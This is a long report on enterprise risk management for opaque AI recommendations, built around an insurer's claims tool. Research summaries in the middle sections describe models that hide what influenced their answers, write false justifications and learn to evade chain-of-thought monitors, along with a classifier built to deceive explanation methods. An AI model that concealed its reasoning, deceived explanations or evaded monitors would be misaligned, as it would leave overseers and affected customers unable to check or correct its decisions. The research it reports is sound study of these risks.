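# Opaque AI Recommendations and Human-AI Systems in Enterprise Risk Management

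## Enterprise risk management and the AI recommendation

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the process by which an organisation identifies, assesses, treats, monitors and reports all its significant risks together. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies practise some version of it. Organisations usually classify these risks as financial, operational, strategic or compliance risks, and some add reputational risk. The reasoning behind ERM is that a board makes better decisions when it can consider an unreliable supplier, a pending lawsuit and a currency exposure together than when each department manages its own risks separately.

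Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that propose decisions, such as granting a loan or denying a claim. An employee accepts or rejects each proposal, often without being able to find out why the system made it. When the result is bad, the fault may lie in the system, the employee, or the way each has come to depend on the other. Risk management researchers and practitioners disagree about whether enterprise risk management, in its ordinary form, can deal with the last of these.

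### One risk through the cycle

A risk with no AI in it shows how the process works. An insurer pays an outside firm to receive, scan and file the documents that customers send in with their claims. If the firm went bankrupt, the insurer could not process claims until it found a replacement. (The example and its figures are invented.)

Somebody first has to notice the dependence, perhaps in a workshop where managers list what could stop their work, or after a near miss. The insurer then enters it in the risk register, which lists each identified risk with its owner, rating and controls. The risk owner is the manager who answers for the risk, here the head of claims. A control is any measure meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful, such as reading the firm's accounts before renewing its contract or having a second person review a large payment.

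The next step is assessment. *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications* (McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede, 2024) describes risk as a function of an event, its likelihood and the extent of its impact. Suppose the head of claims puts the chance of bankruptcy in any year at 5%, and the cost in delayed claims, overtime and lost customers at £2 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of £100,000 a year. *Managing New Technology* (Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata, 2022) reports that most research on technology risk inside organisations works in this way, but that with new technologies both the risk and the means of observing it may be uncertain.

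Few managers have figures that good, so organisations commonly use a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood and its impact. On five-point scales, the bankruptcy might score 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The grid is quick to use and lets a committee compare different kinds of risk, but it loses some information. If the committee multiplies the two scores, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same result.

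Treatment means choosing what to do about the risk. The insurer could avoid it by bringing the scanning in-house, or transfer it by buying business interruption insurance. It could limit the damage by keeping a second firm on standby. It could also accept the risk and write a plan for a stoppage, or postpone the decision because it lacks time or a good option. Suppose it pays £30,000 a year for a standby contract that would shorten the stoppage from three weeks to three days and cut the loss from £2 million to £400,000. The expected loss would fall from £100,000 a year to £20,000, a reduction of £80,000, which is more than the contract costs.

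Expected loss does not settle the matter alone. An organisation also has a risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. If the insurer's board has ruled that nothing may stop claims payments for more than a week, a possible three-week stoppage breaks the rule however improbable it is. The insurer would then have to act even if the standby contract cost more than it saved. The finished entry might look like this:

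| Risk | Owner | Likelihood | Impact | Controls | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document firm fails and claims processing stops | Head of claims | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 before the standby contract, 3 of 5 with it | Quarterly check of the firm's accounts; standby contract, with a yearly trial | In three months |

The last two columns cover monitoring. The head of claims reads the accounts each quarter and once a year has the standby firm process a day's post. Reporting takes the rating to a risk committee and then, if the risk is large enough, to the board. It also brings together risks from across the enterprise. The insurer's IT department may have hired the same document firm to store its backups, and may have recorded that as a separate, moderate risk. Only someone who reads both entries will notice that the firm's bankruptcy would cut off both the claims documents and the backups.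 Toye Scott and colleagues write that existing risk functions vary in capability and in how well they coordinate, and that a central aim of ERM is to improve both and give a single picture of risk across the enterprise.

The cycle then repeats, usually on a fixed schedule. This suits bankruptcy risk because a firm's finances tend to worsen over months, so a quarterly review has a fair chance of catching the decline. Everybody also recognises bankruptcy when it happens, and one manager can plausibly answer for it.

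### Who runs the process, and by what framework

Large organisations usually divide risk management among three groups, which practitioners call the three lines. Business units such as the claims department take the risks and operate the controls. A separate risk function designs the risk register, sets the rating scales and challenges ratings that look too optimistic. Internal audit, which typically answers to a committee of the board, tests whether the arrangements work in practice. For example, an auditor would ask the head of claims for evidence that the yearly trial of the standby firm took place.

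Two general frameworks guide most enterprise risk management (ERM). One comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private initiative of five American accounting, audit and finance bodies. The 2017 edition of its ERM framework has five components and twenty principles, which range from board oversight and risk appetite to reporting. The other, ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out principles and a general process for managing any risk. One of its principles is that risk management should detect and respond to changes in good time.

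Neither framework guarantees much about what a given company does. Toye Scott and colleagues cite a warning from Power, a long-standing critic of the field, that ERM is an "umbrella concept" and that managers should not assume it refers to one coherent set of practices. Power at first thought the spread of risk categories had ended in the management of nothing. He and his colleagues have since become more hopeful, arguing that an organisation cannot calculate every risk precisely but benefits from paying attention to how it organises them. A company can truthfully say it has ERM whether it updates a spreadsheet once a year or monitors its main exposures daily. A criticism of how ERM handles AI therefore has to specify a practice. The criticism here concerns the familiar practice of listing events, assigning each to a separate owner, and reviewing them at fixed intervals.

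### Recommendations and automated decisions

In this report, a recommendation is an AI output that proposes a decision a person is formally free to reject, while an automated decision takes effect without anyone confirming it. A bank's fraud system makes an automated decision when it blocks a card at the till based on a fraud score, but it makes a recommendation when it sends the same score to an analyst, who decides whether to telephone the customer. The software may be identical in both cases, because the difference lies in the working rule about what happens next, which a manager can change in an afternoon.

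Many real arrangements combine automated decisions with recommendations. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), a paper that COSO commissioned, describes financial technology companies that use AI models in place of traditional credit scores. The automated process alerts staff to cases that need further review. Applications that don't need review get an automated decision, while those sent to staff may come with a recommendation.

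In a 2020 Deloitte survey of AI adopters, reprinted by Calagna and colleagues, 54% of respondents called bad decisions based on AI recommendations a major or extreme concern, and 55% said the same of liability for decisions and actions by AI systems. No more than 40% felt fully prepared for any risk on the list. The figures are old and record what managers feared rather than what went wrong, but they suggest that having a person at the end of the process had not reassured many managers.

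The word "formally" matters in the definition because an employee who has two minutes for each case, and whose manager asks for an explanation of every disagreement, has little real freedom to reject the system's proposals. The organisation chart still shows a person making the decision, and the risk register will probably list that person's review as a control. How well this control works depends on the combination of the person, the software and the working conditions. Researchers had a name for this kind of dependence long before anyone applied it to AI.

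### Coal, machines and the socio-technical system

A socio-technical system consists of people, technology and working rules, and its results depend on how they interact. The idea comes from research in British coal mines. In 1949 Britain needed cheap coal for its reconstruction, but productivity in the newly nationalised industry lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, was studying working practices that might raise output without much capital. Two of its people, the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, published "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting" in 1951, and the paper made the mines famous among students of organisations.

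Under the older hand-got method, small teams worked short stretches of coal and did every task themselves. The longwall method brought machinery to a single very long face. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the paper, explains that the miners now worked far apart and in separate shifts, each doing part of the job, and no team could see the whole of it. The method was more efficient, but morale suffered and the men began fighting and blaming one another. The equipment worked as intended, but the new layout caused trouble by changing how the men worked together.

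Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, working with modern equipment in largely self-governing groups that swapped jobs and shifts among themselves. Output was high and accidents were few. This discovery had excited Trist and Bamforth most, but the regional coal board did not want attention drawn to an arrangement that gave groups of miners more control. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam, so the 1951 paper dealt only with conventional longwall working.

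Accounts of the term's origin differ. The reference entry *Socio-technical theory* credits the 1951 paper, while *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* dates the concept to about the end of the 1950s. Trist cites his own 1950 paper. It is safest to say that the concept grew out of the mining project that began in 1949, and that the 1951 paper is its best-known early product.

Better evidence for the idea came later, from the Durham coalfield. There the Tavistock researchers found self-governing groups of 40 to 50 men working a longwall face, which managers elsewhere had thought impossible. They compared it with another face that Trist describes as having similar conditions, equipment and personnel, and differing only in how the men organised the work. The self-governing face produced 25% more coal at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. These results call for some caution,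 because Trist helped to lead the programme and believed in it, and because the groups had also devised their own pay system, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, inspecting the machinery and the men separately on both faces would have given no reason to expect a difference of that size.

By the early 1960s the institute had moved on to studying chemical plants and power stations, where the worker's position was closer to that of an office employee using an AI tool today. Trist writes that workers there stood outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring it. Manual skill mattered less than understanding what the process was doing.

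### The claim, and an insurer to test it on

McGrath and colleagues argue that AI systems may reach decisions, recommendations or conclusions by a logic that is not clear to the user, and that the interdependence between these systems and their users creates "a tight socio-technical system of human plus machine". Because that system is also subject to changing laws and social expectations, they conclude that ERM based on a fixed cycle of scheduled reviews is inadequate.

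Calagna and colleagues are less alarmed. They count the inability to understand or explain a model's outputs among the risks of AI, but hold that thoughtful, early use of the COSO framework can mitigate those risks. They wrote for COSO and worked for Deloitte, which sells risk advice, so they would be expected to favour the framework. Their position is still reasonable, because organisations already rely on many things their staff do not understand in detail, from aircraft engines to actuarial tables, and manage them tolerably well.

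AI recommendations are harder to manage when unclear logic and interdependence occur together, because employees then depend on outputs they have no good way to check. If employees cannot follow the tool's reasoning but judge each case independently before they look at its output, the organisation can treat the tool like any supplier of uneven quality, checking its outputs and rejecting the bad ones. If employees rely heavily on the tool but can see its reasons, a supervisor can review those reasons and find the mistakes. The criticism of fixed review cycles holds only if the combined behaviour of people and tool can also change, or do harm, faster than the reviews take place.

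The insurer can serve as a test case. It now buys an AI tool that reads each claim, its supporting documents and the customer's policy, and recommends paying or denying the claim. The company that develops and supplies the tool is the provider, and the insurer, which uses it, is the deployer. The tool handles 10,000 claims a month, or nearly 500 each working day. A claims handler sees each recommendation beside the file and confirms or changes it. Customers hear nothing until a handler has confirmed a decision, so the tool's outputs are recommendations rather than automated decisions. The handlers cannot find out why the tool makes a particular recommendation.

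Under ordinary ERM, the tool would fit easily into the risk register. Toye Scott and colleagues treat model risk, the risk that arises from building and using predictive models, as part of operational risk, which is one of the areas ERM covers. The insurer's head of data might own an entry for wrong recommendations, with the handler's review as its main control. The head of claims might own another for handler mistakes, with training and spot checks as controls. Both entries are sensible, but the tool and the handlers who act on its output also form a joint system, a single unit of risk that neither manager owns. If handlers gradually check less because the tool is usually right, the control in the first entry weakens while its wording and rating stay the same. If the register is reviewed quarterly, the insurer could settle 30,000 claims before the next review is due.

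## Why the reasoning behind a recommendation is unclear

Suppose an AI tool recommends denying an insurance claim. The claims handler cannot find out why, and her manager may not be able to either. An output is opaque when the people who use it or answer for it cannot find out why the system produced it. Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. If the provider keeps the model secret, teaching handlers statistics will not help. A contract could force the provider to hand over the model, but that achieves little if nobody can understand it.

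Much of the discussion goes back to a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) takes three causes of opacity from it: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past examples rather than from a programmer. When an organisation buys its AI from someone else, the provider may also change the model without notice, and the model may be one step in a chain of tools that no one sees in full.

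### Secrecy and lack of training

The provider of the claims tool knows which past claims it used for training, which inputs the model takes and how the model performed in tests. The insurer may know none of this. Providers have commercial reasons to withhold these details, since competitors could use them. Kahn (2026) notes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that hiding part of a language model's reasoning makes it harder for another company to train a smaller model on the outputs.

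Contract terms can solve most of this problem. Before signing, the insurer can ask for the list of inputs, the test results, and the right for an outside auditor to inspect the rest in confidence. Money helps indirectly, because a provider will usually concede more to a large customer. Training the handlers makes no difference because they have nothing to study.

Disclosure helps only people who can interpret it. Asatiani and colleagues count linear regression among the models researchers generally consider explainable, because it uses a limited number of known inputs. But a handler who has never seen a regression coefficient will still find the model opaque, even if the head of data can read it easily. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) ties opacity to the user as well as the system, because a person may be unable in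 practice to understand something that is understandable in principle.

When a recommendation is unclear because staff lack the skill to understand the model, the insurer can solve this by training them or hiring people who already have that skill. The skill has to be available to the person who decides. A claims handler who has two minutes for each claim and no one to ask is no better off if the head of data understands the model.

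### Models too large to read

With some models, even the provider's own engineers cannot explain why the model produced a particular output. Asatiani and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests and displays the path it followed. Gradient boosting improves the tree's performance by adding many more trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Anyone can follow one tree, but it is much harder to follow several hundred whose outputs are added together to produce the answer.

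Neural networks are even harder to understand. They pass the input through layers of simple calculations, and training sets the numbers, called parameters, that govern each calculation. Asatiani and colleagues mention a Google chatbot from 2020 with 2.6 billion parameters, and describe its workings as inscrutable to people even if transparent. Reading one parameter a second would take more than 80 years and would not explain why the chatbot gave any particular reply.

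Wood and Rebera go further, arguing that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. Nobody can fully separate the parts of such a program that people specified from the parts it derived statistically from the data. However, Wood and Rebera count a system as opaque in principle even when the obstacle is mathematics that scientists do not yet know, so research may reduce some of this opacity. For now, an insurer that uses a large neural network cannot get a full explanation of a single recommendation through payment, staff training or negotiation. It can only switch to a different kind of model or seek a partial explanation from outside the network.

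### Silent updates and chains of tools

Providers commonly run the model on their own computers, and the insurer's staff use it through a connection that looks the same from month to month. If the provider retrains or replaces the model, even a good understanding of the old one no longer describes the model in use.

Researchers face the same difficulty. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated an earlier test on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and got a result nearly twice as high as the original. One possible explanation he gives is that the version he reached through an online service had changed since the first test, but he could not confirm this. Wood and Rebera add that when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace it before anyone finishes a full review.

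Contract terms are again the main remedy. The insurer can require advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. Testing costs money, but it can be simple. For example, the insurer could run the same 500 closed claims through the tool every night. A sudden shift in the recommendations would show that something had changed, but not what or why.

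The reasoning is similarly unclear when the tool is an agent, an AI system that carries out several steps with software tools instead of returning one answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code and collaborate with other agents. Suppose the claims tool is an agent. One company's software scans an invoice and reads £1,200 as £7,200. Another company's database gives £1,300 as the usual price of the repair. A language model compares the two figures, and the handler sees a recommendation to deny the claim because the cost is excessive.

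The scanning firm never sees the comparison, the database firm never sees the invoice, and the provider of the language model sees two plausible numbers. The handler could catch the error by opening the invoice, but nothing on her screen suggests that she should. In this case, the insurer needs contracts that require every supplier to record its step, money to store and combine the records, and at least one trained person to interpret them. If the provider has bought some components from subcontractors, the insurer has no contract with those firms and must rely on the provider to require the same records from them. Complete records would show what passed between the steps but would not explain how the language model produced its output.

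### Dividing the credit for a score

When people cannot read a model directly, they often use a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that the model itself or a separate method produces afterward. SHAP, one of the most widely used separate methods, comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint gain among players when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017, treating the model's inputs, or features, as the players and the rise in its score as the gain.

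The credit for a feature *i* is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those features. The sum runs over every possible S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when *i* is added.

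Suppose a tool scores each insurance claim on how likely it is that the insurer should deny it. With no information about a claim, the score is 0.10. Feature A, that the customer claimed within a month of taking out the policy, raises the score to 0.30 on its own. Feature B, that the repair invoice has no date, raises it to 0.20 on its own. With both features, the score is 0.60.

| Order of arrival | Rise when A arrives | Rise when B arrives |
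|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley credit) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.50, the full increase from 0.10 to 0.60, so the list looks complete, but it doesn't show that part of the increase comes from A and B together. On their own, A and B raise the score by only 0.20 and 0.10, a total of 0.30. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present, because the model treats an undated invoice as much more suspicious when the policy is new. The Shapley method splits that 0.20 equally between the two features' credits.

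A model without this interaction could produce the same explanation. If its output were 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.60 with both, each feature would add the same amount whether or not the other was present, and the credits would again be 0.30 and 0.20.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose the tool recommends denial whenever the score is above 0.25, and the handler discovers that the policy's start date was mistyped. The customer has held the policy for years, so feature A does not apply. She subtracts A's credit of 0.30 from the score of 0.60, gets 0.30, and lets the denial stand because the result is still above 0.25. She would be right in the model without an interaction, but in the original model the score for B alone is 0.20, so the tool would have recommended paying.

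Analysts can calculate separate credits for pairs of features, which would show the interaction here. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs and more than a billion possible sets of features, so practical software estimates the credits from a sample and usually shows the user only a short list. The list also describes only how the model scores claims, so a large credit for a missing date shows that the missing date affected the score, but not whether missing dates reliably indicate a bad claim.

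### When explanations disagree

Calculating how much credit each feature gets for a claim's score requires scoring the claim with some features missing. Most models require a value for every input, so the software has to fill the gaps, for instance with values from other customers' claims. Two programs that fill them differently can credit the features differently for the same claim and model, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

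LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several common methods on the same predictions and interviewed data scientists who used them. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, or on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve these differences, and many relied on a favourite method or their own judgement.

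Explanation methods can disagree without all being wrong, because each measures something slightly different about the model. This disagreement lets a provider with several methods show the customer whichever explanation looks best.

Developers can also deliberately disguise how a model makes decisions, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by feeding it artificial cases, many of which look unlike real ones. The researchers built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial one. Because the explanation methods relied largely on the artificial cases, they reported the harmless feature as the reason for decisions that were based on race.

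The researchers built this system to prove that it could be done, and it is not evidence that providers do it. But an insurer that receives its explanations from the provider's own software would have trouble detecting it. (Whether even an honest explanation leads people to better decisions is a separate matter.)

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which seems better than giving a list of credits. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A claims tool might write that the policy excludes flood damage, that the photographs show flood damage, and that the insurer should therefore deny the claim. The handler can follow every step, but she cannot tell by reading them whether they produced the recommendation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output.

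In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, once without help and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Young, who describes the test in detail, lists six types of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key left in the question's formatting, and information from unauthorised access to the answers.

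When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily an honest one. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed this less than 2% of the time. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

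Young then ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The number of parameters a model used was a poor predictor of how often it disclosed hints. Models were less likely to mention hints that cited an expert's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer than hints that involved breaking rules. This matters for an insurer because a claim file may well contain an assessor's opinion or the result of a previous review.

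Young's figures are higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets are hard to compare because his hints were more explicit and his standard for disclosure was broader. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought had disclosed the hint. When Young instead used a keyword search and a panel of three other models as the judge, the overall disclosure rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for expert-opinion hints rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. No person labelled a sample of cases to check which judge was more accurate.

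Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. It may have a simpler explanation, since the question asked for only one answer and a short reply has little room for reasons. Whatever the cause, an insurer that shows its handlers only the final answer gives them the less informative of the two texts.

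Some researchers think tests of this kind make the reasoning look worse than it is. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed at the ACL conference in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. There is also evidence of improvement over older systems. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length disclosed such hints significantly more often than models without that training.

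These objections reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the assessor's opinion decided the case, a handler needs to know that, and she cannot learn it from reasoning that the opinion shaped without being mentioned.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

AI developers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something it should not. The reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for this purpose, as long as it reveals enough to detect the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitoring as imperfect but promising, and warns that developers could lose the ability to do it through their own design decisions.

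In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to alter their written reasoning when asked. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, when reasoning was of moderate length, Astra altered the text of its reasoning as instructed about 61% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed this about 16% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking less than 2%.

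OpenAI qualified this in several ways. Its evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, so a model can apparently behave better while becoming harder to check.

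Part of the debate concerned Astra's design. Kahn explains that an ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as text and reads them back in. Part of Astra's internal structure uses recurrent depth, which passes information repeatedly through the same block of calculations without writing it out. This saves computing power, but Kahn reports that it also means some of the reasoning never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the method so that the reasoning stayed legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design.

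His own company's later research supports that expectation. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect indicators: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they do write. It concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scaled them up, though it acknowledged that both indicators were imperfect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of models before release. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

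A reviewer can miss more violations when it has more text to read. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model reviewed records of violations by another. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The higher miss rate still matters because it suggests that a plausible account can distract a reviewer from the act itself. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research that points to the same danger when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

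Other findings are more encouraging. Exame also mentions studies from the ICML conference in which reading the chain of thought exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal calculations directly instead of relying on its written reasoning. Young cites work suggesting that these calculations contain information about an answer's correctness that the written reasoning leaves out. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring. It might one day warn a provider that an output is unreliable, but it does not yet give a claims handler a reason to put in a letter.

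Most of the 2026 evidence comes from tests of agents that researchers had set up to misbehave or told to hide what they were doing. An insurer gives its claims tool no such instructions. The tests of hints are closer to its situation, and they support using a stated reason as a lead to check against the file. For example, if the tool cites a flood exclusion, the handler can look for one in the policy. If she finds it, she has her own reason for the decision, but she still does not know whether the tool would have recommended denial without the exclusion.

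### Choosing a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should stop relying on post-hoc explanations for important decisions. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models ...* argues for models whose workings a person can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points.

Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to that model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of claims, for example, then on the other 10% it explains a decision the model did not make, and the handler cannot tell which claims those are.

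Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She writes that careful analysts often find little difference between complex and simple models when the data have a clear structure and meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well.

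Unlike Rudin, Asatiani and colleagues hold that complex models often predict better, so an organisation faces a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Both positions can hold, depending on the data. Rudin's view is strong for data that fit neatly into a table, such as a claim's amount, the age of the policy and the number of previous claims. Photographs of a damaged roof and a customer's letter don't fit into a table so easily. A short list of rules cannot interpret the text of a letter, so an insurer that wants a tool to do so will probably need a large neural network somewhere in the process.

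An insurer may not need a true account of the whole process behind a recommendation. Young mentions a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and the code then produces the answer. The code is a true account of the final step because it is what ran. However, the translation can be wrong, and the method fails when a question is too open-ended to translate. An insurer could still apply the same idea to routine claims. A language model would extract dates and amounts, which a handler could compare with the documents, and a published set of rules would determine the recommendation.

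The insurer can use its own past claims to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the scorecard over the opaque tool. Suppose the opaque tool gives a wrong recommendation on 4% of claims and the scorecard on 5%. At 10,000 claims a month, the scorecard makes 100 more mistakes. Those mistakes harm customers, so anyone who prefers the scorecard has to show that handlers who can see its rules would catch enough additional mistakes to make up the difference.

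### Performance without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London offers a different reply to Rudin in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He accepts that some models are opaque but denies that this is enough reason to reject them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and medicine still depends on treatments whose mechanisms are uncertain. Evidence that these treatments help patients justifies their use. London argues that people should judge an AI system in the same way, by carefully testing its accuracy and reliability in the task they mean to use it for. Demanding explanations could lead them to choose a less accurate system and harm more patients.

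Wood and Rebera defend opaque systems on other grounds. They hold that people with sound judgement and enough knowledge of what a system can do may use it responsibly without understanding how it works. They imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator cannot tell why, but he can see on the video that the person has no weapon, and take no action. Their main concern is military use, and they accept that the argument needs adapting to other fields.

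The example works because the operator can quickly check the output against something other than the system. A claims handler can do the same when the tool recommends denial because a receipt is missing, since she can look for the receipt. But if it recommends denial because the claim resembles past frauds, she has nothing comparable to check and little basis for her own judgement. The case for using the tool then rests on its test results, perhaps together with limits on where the insurer uses it.

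Test results also have weaknesses. A provider can replace a model overnight, and the old results do not carry over to the new one. A tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong often for a particular group of customers. Asatiani and colleagues warn that systematic bias in an inscrutable system may be invisible both to the people who work with it and to the people it affects. An error rate also does not explain why an insurer refused a particular customer's claim, which she may have a legal right to know.

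For an insurer, the hardest part may be getting the results, whereas a drug trial records what happens to patients in both groups. An audit may later find a claim that was wrongly paid, but when the insurer wrongly denies a claim and the customer gives up, the closed file looks the same as a correct denial. The tool's record can then appear excellent because nobody has counted its mistakes. To count them, the insurer would have to reopen a random sample of denied claims each month and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the tool's recommendations.

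## How people act on recommendations they cannot check

In an invented example, a claims handler opens a file about a leak under a kitchen sink. The customer wants £3,800 for ruined cupboards and flooring. The AI tool recommends denying the claim. Its one-line explanation is that the damage was gradual, which the policy excludes. The file also holds the policy, six photographs, a repair estimate and a three-page report from a plumber.

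She can verify some of this. The policy does exclude gradual damage. The photographs show swollen wood and staining, which either a slow leak or a burst pipe left unnoticed over a long weekend would cause. The plumber's report would probably settle the question, but it takes six minutes to read and she has two minutes for each claim. At that pace she decides about 210 claims in a seven-hour day. If the tool is wrong on 4% of claims, about eight of that day's recommendations are wrong, and she can't tell from her screen which ones they are.

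When the tool recommends denying a claim, the reviewer can agree with one click. To pay the claim, she has to choose a reason code, write a note and send the file to her supervisor, who sees a monthly count of her disagreements. If she confirms a wrong denial and the customer gives up, nobody will trace the mistake to her, but if she pays a claim that the tool was right to reject, an auditor may find the payment with her name on it. Even a conscientious reviewer with little faith in the software could end up confirming nearly everything.

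Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise a problem and has enough control to act on it. The handler has that control, at least formally. The insurer can measure whether she can recognise a problem.

### Catch rate and false-override rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the human reviewer corrects. The false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The insurer needs both figures because a handler could get a perfect catch rate by overruling every recommendation, or a perfect false-override rate by overruling none. How often handlers disagree with the tool is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't separate corrected errors from false overrides.

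Signal detection theory can help interpret the pair. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as telling an aircraft from noise on a radar screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI, where the signal is a wrong recommendation. Suppose every recommendation makes the handler suspicious to some degree. Wrong ones make her more suspicious on average, but some correct ones make her more suspicious than some wrong ones. She overrules the tool when her suspicion passes a threshold.

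Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups are in her mind. The criterion, c, measures how high she sets the threshold:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]

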